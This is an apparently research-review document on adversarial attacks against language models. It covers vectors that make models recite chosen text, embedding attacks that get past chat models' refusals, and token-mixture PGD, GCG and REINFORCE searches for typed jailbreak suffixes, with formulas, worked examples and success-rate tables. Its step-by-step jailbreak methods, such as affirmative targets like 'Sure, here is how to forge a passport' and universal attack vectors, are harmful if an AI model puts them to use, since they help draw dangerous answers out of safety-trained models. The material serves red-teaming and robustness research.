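Neither study shows that Pythia-2.8B is harder to control than Pythia-1.4B in absolute terms. With one vector, Fort's t_max was 124 tokens for both models. His κ of 128 for Pythia-1.4B includes trials that changed only some of a vector's numbers, and without these it is 119. In Kuratov and colleagues' test on books, the larger model reached 128 tokens and the smaller 160, but these were adjacent lengths in the series tested. On random words the two models were practically equal. The result to explain is that 25% more width brought no gain.

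Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models are undertrained for their size. The search for the vectors may also have worked poorly. Tarasov and colleagues found that a hundredfold larger optimisation step raised the length that Pythia-1.4B could recite from 188 tokens to 558, but made no consistent difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Fort used one step size for all his models, as did Kuratov and colleagues, and this may have worked poorly for Pythia-2.8B. Tarasov and colleagues tested no Pythia model larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether step size was the problem.

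The choice of method can change how fast control appears to grow with model size. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B, the length of the recited text doubled from 80 tokens to 160 in Kuratov and colleagues' tests, but grew about fiftyfold, from 11 tokens to 544, in Tarasov and colleagues' tests. Tarasov and colleagues too used a single step size for the three models, and it may have been too large for the smallest.

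These measurements are lower bounds on what an attacker could do, since a better search could find a better vector. For example, Tarasov and colleagues built the vector from 256 adjustable directions instead of changing each of its numbers separately. This increased the length of text that SmolLM2-1.7B could recite from 335 tokens to 957.

### From correct predictions to a recited text

A model can predict nearly every token of a text correctly and still fail to recite it. Tarasov and colleagues optimised vectors until Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly, but when the model wrote by itself, it reproduced 0.4% of the text. The remaining prediction errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model continued a different text.

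Fort's t_max is even further from recitation, because it allows half of the predictions to be wrong. His figure of 128 tokens for Pythia-1.4B therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could make the model write a chosen paragraph of that length. Exact recitation works at shorter lengths. In one demonstration, Fort changed the first token's embedding in the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the embedding's 1,024 numbers made the model answer "turtle", and changing all of them made it recite 40 tokens of a poem.

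To get reliable recitation, Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the target one token at a time, moving on only when the model predicted every token correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens, but it reproduced only about 68% of the text when generating it on its own. Some correct tokens had scored barely higher than the runner-up, and the software rounds slightly differently when it generates a text than when it checks one. This difference was enough to change a token, and every token after it could then be wrong.

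Requiring each correct token to lead by a clear margin solved this problem but shortened the text the model could be made to recite. With a version of this rule that gave perfect recitation, the average length fell to 700 tokens. An attacker who can't control exactly how the model runs may therefore get only about half the length reported in the best results.

An attacker who can set vectors at every layer can dictate much more text. With one trained vector per layer, Tarasov and colleagues got Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 4,096 tokens, compared with about 400 when they controlled only the input. The attack used 16 times as many numbers to produce about ten times as much text, so it produced somewhat less text per number.

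None of these studies tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the theory's prediction for the 405-billion-parameter Llama remains unchecked. Tarasov and colleagues report results for several more families, and in each of them the largest model could recite the most tokens. Qwen3-4B reached 512 tokens and Qwen3-8B reached 774, and depth can't explain the difference because both have 36 layers. But Llama-3.1-8B, with four fewer layers, reached almost twice as many tokens as Qwen3-8B, so size alone is a poor guide when comparing different families.

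### Models with nothing to refuse

Fort and Kuratov et al. used base models, which are not trained to refuse requests. Their experiments therefore measure how much text an attacker can make a model recite, not how easily someone could get a harmful answer from a safety-trained model.

Vectors optimised for recitation would be a poor tool for that purpose. Tarasov and colleagues found that they lowered a model's accuracy when it only had to pick the best continuation, and lowered it far more when it had to write its own answers. They tested written answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A vector optimised to encode the whole prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero, and the model produced no valid answers. A random vector did little harm, so the damage came from the optimisation and not simply from the presence of an unfamiliar vector.

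They traced the damage by blocking attention to the vector in some of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on the continuation test, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking it only in later layers left accuracy low, even though those layers attended to the vector most. The early processing that lets the model recite the text also interferes with its answers.

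## Experiments that draw harmful answers through the input embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether embedding attacks can overcome chat models' refusals and reported success rates of up to 100%. In several later tests with stricter scoring or a perturbation budget, the rates were between about 17% and 72%, depending on the model. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a success.

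### The attack step by step

The attacker first chooses a target, an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For "How do I forge a passport?" it might be "Sure, here is how to forge a passport". Schwinn and colleagues append extra vectors to the request and adjust them to lower the loss on this target, known as the cross-entropy loss. There is no budget, and each step changes every number in every extra vector at once:

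new e = e − α · sign(gradient of the loss at e)

Here e stands for the extra vectors and α for the step size. The update uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −0.01), the vector (0.2, −0.1) becomes (0.1, 0). Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a rescaled version and one with momentum, but the signed version was the most stable.

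Changing all the vectors together makes the attack fast. On Llama-2, an open-weight chat model from 2023, it took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with about 1,330 seconds for GCG, the token-level search. The attack needed an average of nine steps to make the model's reply begin affirmatively.

An individual attack finds new vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works on many requests, by minimising the average of their losses:

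(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

L₁ is the loss for the first request and its target, and N is the number of requests. The attacker can then append the optimised vectors to a new request without further optimisation. Neither attack requires an example of a harmful answer, because the target contains only the opening of an answer.

### Results on Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral

For the first version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. They ran each attack for 200 steps and checked a reply at every tenth, so each request had 20 chances to count as a success. Their text gives a cumulative success rate of 100% for almost every individual attack, but their table shows more variation:

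| Model | Any reply, 1 vector | Any reply, 20 vectors | First affirmative reply, 1 vector | First affirmative reply, 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 89.4% | 100% | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 99.4% | 93.1% | 98.1% |

Of the three models, the results on Llama-2 are the best evidence of how well the attack overcomes refusals. Vicuna had little safety training of its own, and the Mistral model is the base version, which its developer hadn't trained to refuse. High success rates on those two models are therefore only weak evidence.

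Keyword scoring probably explains some of the failures too. Universal attacks on Mistral succeeded on 508 of 520 requests (97.7%). Schwinn and colleagues list the 12 requests that never succeeded, and all of them contain "illegal" or "legally". *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that keyword lists of this kind can misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains a word such as "illegal".

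The published version replaced the keywords with a judge model and AdvBench with the standard requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Individual attacks now succeeded on 100% of requests for all three models, again counting a request as a success if any of 20 replies was one. They also reached 100% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters. Because the attacks succeeded on every request at both sizes, the result can't show which size is easier to attack.

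Universal attacks worked well on requests not used in the optimisation. In the first version, the cumulative success rate on unseen requests was between 97.7% and 100% for the three models. Reaching these rates would require trying vectors from 20 stages of the optimisation on each request. With only the final vectors, the rate ranged from 67% to 98%. In the published version, vectors optimised for Llama-2 on half of the HarmBench requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half.

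Universal vectors can also help an attacker who needs ordinary text. Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token doesn't give a working prompt, so Schwinn and colleagues asked the attacked Llama-2 to write text attacks instead. They generated 200 attacks for each unseen request and succeeded on 43.6% of them. Without the vectors, Llama-2 generally declined to write such attacks, and the success rate was zero.

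### Comparison with fine-tuning

Anyone who can run an embedding attack can also fine-tune the model, so the attack matters in practice mainly if it uses fewer resources or works better than fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, training only a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned model answered 88.8% of unseen harmful requests. A universal embedding attack matched this after nine steps and reached 91.6% after 20, while using considerably less memory.

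The 88.8% for fine-tuning in this comparison may be left over from the paper's first version, since the second version gives the same figure even though the requests and the scoring changed. The fine-tuning was also modest, a short run on 100 examples.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and chose the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, on a scale from zero to one. Harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, whereas an embedding attack raised the StrongREJECT scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only mildly.

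Schwinn and colleagues measure whether an attack can produce at least one harmful reply, while Hossain and colleagues grade the quality of the replies. An embedding attack could therefore get past refusals with less computation than fine-tuning and still produce worse answers.

Schwinn and colleagues checked the quality of the text by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Attacked models' replies had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. This suggests that the attack didn't turn the output into gibberish, but repetitive text also has low perplexity. They also ran a classifier that detects toxic language. Attacked Llama-2 scored significantly higher than both the original and the fine-tuned model. Mistral's score also rose, but Vicuna's did not change significantly. The classifier mostly recognises explicit language, so it could miss dangerous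 instructions that are politely worded.

### From an affirmative opening to a harmful answer

At each check, Schwinn and colleagues placed the target text, an agreeable opening to the answer, after the optimised vectors and let the model generate the next 100 tokens. Someone who runs the model can do the same, so this is a realistic attack. But the success rates reflect the combined effect of the vectors and the supplied opening.

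Li and colleagues repeated the attack on four models and had each model write its whole reply. They scored the final reply to each request in two ways, once with refusal keywords and once with two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both had to call it harmful:

| Model | AdvBench, keywords | AdvBench, judges | HarmBench, keywords | HarmBench, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 80.0% | 33.4% |
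| Llama-2-7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 66.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 18.3% | 47.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 92.2% | 16.9% |

The problem is clearest with Llama-3.2-3B. On AdvBench, the attack removed the refusal phrases from 83% of its replies, but the judges agreed that only 18% were harmful. Across all four models and both collections, keyword matching wrongly counted about a third of replies as successful attacks and missed harmful answers in about 15%, often because the model had added a warning.

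Li and colleagues read some of the replies on which keyword matching and judges gave different verdicts, including replies to three other attacks. One attacked model responded to a request about explosives with an agreeable opening and a list of baking ingredients. Others repeated the same two letters hundreds of times, refused in Chinese, or turned a request for malicious code into a film script. An affirmative target does not prevent such replies, because the loss covers only the opening.

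This also allows overfitting, where the vectors get better at producing the target while the answers stop improving or get worse. In the first version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues found that universal vectors from the last step worked less well than vectors from earlier steps. On Vicuna, going from five vectors to 20 lowered the final success rate from 87% to 71%. On Llama-2, when they optimised on a quarter of the requests instead of half, the final success rate on unseen requests rose from 67% to 89% with five vectors but fell from 80% to 67% with 20. They attribute the improvement to fewer optimisation steps.

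In a universal attack on Llama-2, replies were toxic more often when the loss was lower. Making the target probable seems to help the attacker get past the refusal, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer.

A reply that satisfies a judge may still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, or whether aiming for an affirmative opening leads a model to make up more information. False instructions may not work, so these success rates probably overstate how much the answers would help an attacker in practice.

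### Changing the request's own embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues had left the request's embeddings alone for fear of degrading the answers. Li and colleagues tested whether this caution was necessary. Their own attack adds no vectors and shifts the embeddings of the existing prompt, with a penalty for moving them:

total loss = target loss + λ · (squared distance from the original embeddings)

A larger λ increases the penalty for moving the embeddings, but there is no fixed limit on how far they can move. In all the tests, the real token nearest to each shifted embedding was still the original token, so converting the embeddings back to text gave the same prompt.

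Depending on the model, two judges agreed that 72% to 79% of replies to AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of replies to HarmBench requests were harmful. Overall, only 19% of replies avoided refusal phrases without being harmful. Small shifts in the embeddings evidently leave most requests intact, so the fear that they would ruin the answers was largely unfounded.

It is less clear that shifting the request's embeddings is the stronger attack. Li and colleagues gave their method up to four attempts per request, each with a different target, but gave the appended-vector attack only one. After the first attempt, their method had a lower success rate than the appended vectors on three of the four models by keyword scoring on AdvBench, including Llama-2 (22% versus 41%). They report judge scores only after all the attempts, so the extra attempts may account for much of their method's advantage.

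*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences, reports that unrestricted attacks on the prompt's embeddings almost always succeeded, whichever defence the model had. The successful vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the originals, so a limit on how far they could move would have to be very tight to make a difference. The researchers instead limited how many numbers the attacker could change, for instance to 112 of the 3,584 in each embedding of Gemma 2 9B, which is a fraction f of 1/32 in Fort's formula.

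### Attacks with a fixed budget

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, did set a limit on distance. They shifted the request's embeddings in the direction that raised the model's score for a target token, and limited how far each number could move. Their simplest method was the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on images, and they compared it with PGD. The test requests came from HarmBench, and for each model they left out those that it answered without an attack. This left 280 of 320 requests for Llama-2-7B and 294 for Qwen2.5-3B. The success rates were:

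| Gradient | Steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Exact | 2 | 16.5% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Exact | 5 | 32.4% | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| Exact | 10 | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |
| Predicted | 1 | 6.8% | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Predicted | 10 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 15.4% |

With exact gradients, every increase in the number of steps raised the success rate, so more than ten steps would probably have raised it further within the same budget. Ciosek and colleagues also chose the budgets to suit the attack with predicted gradients, which was the focus of their work. An attacker who tuned the settings for PGD might do better.

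The results don't show an effect of model size. The three models range only from 3 to 7 billion parameters, and they differ in developer and age. Ciosek and colleagues chose models released in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to cover different levels of safety training. The newest, Qwen3-4B, was the hardest to attack, but the 2023 model was harder to attack than the 2024 one.

### Predicting the gradient

Computing an exact gradient requires a run forward through the whole model and another backward. Ciosek and colleagues avoid the backward run by predicting the gradient from a hidden state, which is an activation in one of the middle layers. The prediction is linear:

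predicted gradient = A·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and A and b are numbers fitted in advance on examples with known gradients. The model only has to run up to the chosen layer, which saves more time.

The theory behind this concerns idealised networks whose layers are extremely wide. In such networks, under some further assumptions, the hidden state and the gradient jointly follow a normal distribution. The best possible prediction is then linear, with

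A = Cov(G, H) · Cov(H, H)⁻¹ and b = mean(G) − A · mean(H)

G is the gradient, H is the hidden state and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For example, suppose G and H are single numbers, H has mean 2 and variance 4, G has mean 1, and their covariance is 2. Then A is 0.5 and b is 0, so a hidden state of 4 gives a predicted gradient of 2. Real language models don't meet these assumptions, but the formula still gives the best linear prediction, though a nonlinear one might be better.

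The predictions were rough. On Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient had the right sign for about 61% of the numbers, where guessing would give 50%. That was enough for some one-step attacks to succeed. On Qwen3-4B, prediction raised attacks per second from 5.1 to 60.5 but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. Successful attacks per second therefore rose from 0.65 to 4.11, a gain of 532%.

Taking more steps helped little or not at all, probably because the errors accumulate. With ten steps, predicted gradients succeeded about a ninth to a third as often as exact ones. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, predicted gradients never succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, while ten-step PGD with exact gradients succeeded on 30% and 26% of requests, respectively.

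Successes per second is also an odd measure for an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request, since they would accept a few more seconds for a much better chance of success. It leaves out the time needed to fit A and b. For one attack on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took about 160 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 requests, far more than the HarmBench test set contains. The method makes more sense for a developer who needs many attacked examples to train or test a model.

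### Why the success rates differ

Llama-2-7B appears in all three sets of embedding experiments, with success rates from 39% to 100%:

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, first version (AdvBench) | 20 added vectors, no budget | No refusal phrase in any of 20 replies | 100% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, first version (AdvBench) | 20 added vectors, no budget | No refusal phrase in the first affirmative reply | 68.5% |
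| Schwinn and colleagues, published version (HarmBench) | Added vectors, no budget | Judge calls any of 20 replies harmful | 100% |
| Li and colleagues' repeat (HarmBench) | Added vectors, no budget | Two judges call the final reply harmful | 39.4% |
| Ciosek and colleagues (HarmBench) | The request's embeddings, within a budget | Harmful reply after ten steps | 49.3% |

The results are compatible because the attacks had different limits. Schwinn and colleagues allowed 200 steps, any distance and 20 chances per request, whereas Ciosek and colleagues allowed ten steps within a fixed distance and tested only the final perturbation. Ciosek and colleagues also left out 40 requests that Llama-2 answered without an attack. Counting those as successes would have raised its rate from 49% to about 56%.

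The gap between Schwinn and colleagues' 100% and Li and colleagues' 39% is more surprising, because both used added vectors without a budget. Schwinn and colleagues supplied the affirmative opening and counted an attack as successful if any of 20 replies succeeded. Li and colleagues did neither, required two judges to agree, and used a wider selection of HarmBench requests. They were also presenting a rival attack, so they may not have tuned the older one as carefully as its inventors did.

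If the judge is reliable, the cumulative success rate without a budget is the more relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether an attacker could ever get a harmful answer. Bounded attacks are better for comparing models, because they can reveal differences that don't show when the success rate is 100% on every model.

### Recent models and reasoning

The attack still works on some models newer than Llama-2. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) re-ran it on six open-weight models in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. It succeeded on 81% of requests on average across the six models, and on 58% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B, the most recent model that Li, Ciosek and colleagues tested, was among the hardest to attack in both studies.

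Models that reason before answering may be harder to attack by dictating the start of their response, because they can reconsider the request before they reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) supports this for attacks that use ordinary text. Reasoning consistently protected models against these attacks, although the improvement was only 5.8% for one particularly misleading version. Its benefit against attacks placed in the prompt varied between models and sets of requests. An attacker with the weights could also optimise vectors to steer the reasoning itself, so this protection may not carry over to embedding attacks.

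## Projected gradient descent over mixtures of tokens

An attacker who can only type text can't give the model arbitrary vectors. In 2024 Geisler and colleagues searched over weighted mixtures of real tokens and ended with a string that can be typed. On Vicuna-7B their method did about as well as GCG, the standard search for such strings, in as little as a tenth of the time. Finding text that works is still much harder than finding vectors that work, because most of an attack's effect tends to disappear when the attacker turns vectors back into words. Much of the later work is on reducing that loss.

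### GCG, the standard token search

In GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker appends a suffix of tokens to a harmful request and changes one token at a time to make an affirmative reply more likely. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) divides each step into four parts: compute the gradient, list the most promising replacements for each position, run the model on a random batch of them, and keep the swap with the lowest loss.

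The gradient serves as a cheap forecast. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, a token v with embedding e(v) gets the score

score(v) = −g · e(v)

A higher score means a larger predicted drop in the loss. The prediction is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and the embeddings of real tokens are far apart, so GCG has to run the model to check each candidate.

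*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the score also mixes direction with distance. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0). A token that lies (2, 0) away from the current one is in that direction and scores 2. A token that lies (3, 4) away scores 3 and ranks higher, although the move is mostly sideways. Ranking tokens first by direction raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps.

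Attacks of this kind typically run the model more than 100,000 times, according to Geisler and colleagues. The researchers wanted an attack that used little enough compute for large-scale testing and for adversarial training, where a developer constantly needs new attacks.

### One step, with three tokens

Their method gives each position in the suffix one weight per vocabulary entry and feeds the model the weighted sum of the token embeddings:

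e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_V e_V

A real token is a mixture with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on all the others. Each step of the search takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss, corrects the weights with two projections, then rounds them to real tokens and evaluates the resulting text.

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a gradient step might leave one position with the weights (0.7, 0.6, −0.1). These aren't a valid mixture, because one weight is negative and the sum is 1.2. The valid mixtures form a shape called the simplex, which for three tokens is a triangle with a real token at each corner. The simplex projection moves the weights to the nearest point of this triangle. It subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. The number is chosen so that the resulting weights sum to 1. Here it is 0.15, and the result is (0.55, 0.45, 0), which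 removes the third token from the mixture.

The remaining weights are still far from a single token. Geisler and colleagues measure this with the Gini index, a form of entropy:

G = 1 − (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_V²)

G is 0 for a real token and grows as the weights spread out. For (0.55, 0.45, 0) it is 0.495, just below the maximum of 0.5 for two tokens. The entropy projection lowers it to a chosen target, say 0.32. Mixtures of the same n tokens with the same Gini index all lie at the same distance from the even mixture, in which every token has the weight 1/n:

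R = √(1 − G − 1/n)

With n = 2 and G = 0.32, R is about 0.424. The current mixture is 0.071 from the even mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the projection moves it in the same direction to six times that distance, at (0.8, 0.2, 0). With more than two tokens, this move can make a weight negative. If it does, the simplex projection runs again, and the index may miss its target in that step, though repeated steps eventually reach it.

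Rounding keeps the token with the largest weight at each position, in this case the first. The attacker runs the model on the rounded text and saves that text if its loss is the lowest so far. The search then continues from the mixture. If many steps pass without producing a better text, the search restarts from the best one found.

The method can also vary the length of the suffix. Each position gets a number between 0 and 1, and the model adds the logarithm of that number to the attention scores. A token at 1 counts fully, a token at 0 is ignored, and values in between reduce the attention a token receives.

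### A condition that seems to be reversed

The entropy algorithm printed in the 2024 paper would not produce the result above, because it never sharpens a blurred mixture. It leaves a mixture alone if its distance from the even mixture is R or less, and rescales it otherwise. The mixture (0.55, 0.45, 0) is at a distance of 0.071, which is less than the R of 0.424, so it would stay as it is. A sharper mixture such as (0.9, 0.1, 0) would be blurred to (0.8, 0.2, 0).

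In the follow-up *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) say the projection is meant to keep the weights close to those of a single token, but they reprint the same condition. It is probably a misprint that doesn't affect their own experiments, but it could have misled anyone who rebuilt the method from the paper, including a group at Florida State University that did so for the comparisons described below.

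### The results on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared their method with GCG and with GBDA, a relaxation from 2021. GBDA also optimises weights over the vocabulary, but it adds random noise and feeds the model samples that look almost like single tokens. Nothing in GBDA forces the underlying weights to concentrate on one token, so the final rounding can still change a lot. On Vicuna-7B, version 1.3, the results were:

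| Attack | Success rate at 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Vicuna had little safety training and the success rates come from matching refusal phrases. Rates measured this way can mean little. GBDA reached 40%, although Geisler and colleagues also report that it barely gave the target reply a meaningful probability.

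The lead over GCG is also small. With 100 requests, the difference between 87% and 83% is four requests, which is well within chance. Geisler and colleagues also tuned PGD on Vicuna with 50 of the benchmark's requests. The speedup is more convincing, although it depends on attacking many requests together. They ran PGD on 25 requests at once and divided the time by 25, so attacking a single request would take longer than the time in the table.

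Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, gives little support to the entropy projection. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.092 without variable length or the entropy projection, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were 0.009 to 0.014, so either addition may have had no effect. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to their relaxation, which optimises the weights directly and projects them back onto the simplex.

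### Why the attack weakens on the way back to words

Rounding a vector to the nearest token discards nearly all the information the attacker put into it. For Llama-2-7B, about 15 of the 65,536 bits in Fort's count remain. The nearest token may also be far from the vector. If a position holds 0.55 of one token and 0.45 of another, rounding moves the embedding 45% of the distance between them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it moves the embedding only 20%, which is why attackers sharpen the mixture before rounding.

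In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single vector to make a reasoning model go on reasoning without ever giving an answer. When they put the vector before each of 50 maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation.

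They tried several remedies. One was to add random noise during the optimisation, to find a vector that would still work after being moved. The optimisation succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's own embedding values, but the attack still failed after rounding. This was possibly because nothing limited the vector's length, so it could have grown until the noise hardly mattered, which would have taken it even further from any real token. Rounding every few hundred steps didn't help either. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't get smaller. Other ways of measuring which token is nearest also failed.

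Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the model's existing token embeddings with the vector. Typing that token then triggered the attack in all four models they tested, with a 100% success rate. But the victim has to run the altered model, so this isn't a text attack on the original.

Their test is hard because a single token gives the attacker little control, and a token other than the nearest might have worked better. But rounding causes a similar loss with longer suffixes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) used the free-vector attack of Schwinn and colleagues, rounded 20 optimised vectors to their nearest tokens, and succeeded on only 6% of requests to Llama-2.

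Mixtures make the conversion to tokens easier but don't remove the problem. In one example on Falcon-7B, Geisler and colleagues' projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to ten, which still leaves 10²⁰ possible texts for a 20-token suffix. They report that the search can take many steps to find a better text, and conclude that working text appears much harder to find than a working mixture. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also calls gradient attacks on text brittle because of the conversion to tokens.

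### Later ways to stay close to real tokens

Jacob Chacko and colleagues returned to free vectors and added a penalty that keeps them near the average token embedding, ē:

total loss = target loss + (λ/2) · (sum of squared distances from ē)

Most tokens cluster around this average, ē, so a vector near it should have a real token close by. In practice, the method, called regularised relaxation, applies the penalty through weight decay, which shrinks each vector slightly at every step. This pulls the vector towards zero rather than exactly towards ē, but ē is close to zero.

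Another method from the same group works with mixtures and needs no simplex projection. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of adding to them:

new w = w · exp(−η · gradient) / Z

Here η is the step size and Z is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. If the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the exponential factors are 2, 1 and 0.5, the products are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.4, gives about (0.71, 0.21, 0.07). The weights stay positive, so tokens never drop out of the mixture as they do with the simplex projection.

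Biswas and colleagues therefore add a penalty that is smallest when one token has all the weight. They also add an entropy term, but its formula, as printed, rewards spreading the weights, which works against the penalty. The largest weight at each position still rose markedly with both terms. They prove that the basic method converges for sufficiently smooth models, but the proof doesn't cover the version with Adam that they used. The proof also covers only the loss of the mixture, which can be low even when the attack fails after the mixture is rounded to actual tokens.

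The two papers use the same 200 requests and report identical figures for the older attacks, so their results fit in one table. A reply counted as harmful only if one judge model said so and another gave it a score above 5:

| Model | Free vectors, rounded | PGD on mixtures | GCG | Exponentiated gradient | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 20.5% | 38.0% |
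| Vicuna-7B | 19.0% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 31.5% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT-7B | 20.5% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 45.5% | 52.0% |

Regularised relaxation has the highest rate on every model. Biswas and colleagues don't include it in their comparison, although it is earlier work from the same group.

The older attacks may look weaker here than they are. Jacob Chacko and colleagues gave every method 250 steps, half of GCG's usual number and a twentieth of what Geisler and colleagues gave PGD in 2025. PGD relies on many steps that each take little compute, so giving every method the same number puts it at a disadvantage. The group also had to write its own version of PGD because the original code wasn't public. Biswas and colleagues found that the error from relaxation stayed large despite the entropy projection,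 as one would expect if they had followed the printed condition.

Weight decay, which pulls the optimised vectors towards the average embedding, explains only part of regularised relaxation's success. Without it, the method succeeded on 33% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 40.5% with the strongest weight decay tested. Ordinary rounded vectors succeeded on 6%, so most of the improvement must come from other changes, such as a different optimiser and a varying step size. Weight decay made a much bigger difference on Vicuna, raising the rate from 19.5% to 58.5%.

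*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) returns to the idea behind GBDA. It lowers a "temperature" during the search so that the mixture gradually hardens into single tokens and should need little rounding at the end. Apart from some added noise, the weights are proportional to exp(score/temperature). For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

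Cakar and colleagues' method, Soft-GCG, took about 2.5 minutes on Llama-2-7B, where GCG took 81, and had a higher success rate as measured by keyword matching. But keyword matching is an unreliable measure of harm. In another experiment in the same paper, it counted 39% of Llama-2's replies as harmful with no attack and 76% after a short GCG run, while two judge models found none harmful in either case. The paper didn't use a judge model for Soft-GCG, so it isn't clear how often the method produces a harmful answer.

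### Changing the target instead of the search

Better rounding doesn't help if the model's reply opens by agreeing to the request but contains nothing harmful. In one example from Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper, GCG found a suffix that gave a Gemma model a more than 60% chance of starting its reply with the target words, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly.

Their solution is to optimise for replies that a judge model calls harmful. At each step they collect up to four replies, including the model's most probable one, a random one, and the most promising harmful one seen so far. The judge gives each reply a reward R between 0 and 1. The attack then follows

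Σ (Rᵢ − average of the other rewards) · gradient of log P(replyᵢ)

where P is the probability that the model gives that reply. If three replies get rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their multipliers are 0.75, −0.3 and −0.45. The search makes the harmful reply more probable and the other two less so. This way of learning from rewards is called REINFORCE, and it works with both GCG and PGD. On 200 HarmBench requests, with a judge model scoring one reply per request, the success rates were:

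| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B (1.5) | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in every case. For GCG, the same judge provided the rewards and scored the final replies, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The PGD results are better evidence because a different judge model provided the rewards for PGD.

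The table also gives a fairer comparison of the two searches than the 2024 test on Vicuna. With a fixed opening, PGD did much better than GCG on Llama-3 and much worse on Llama-2, so neither is the stronger attack in general. REINFORCE reduces PGD's speed advantage, because generating and judging replies made each PGD step take about 33 times as long and each GCG step about nine times as long.

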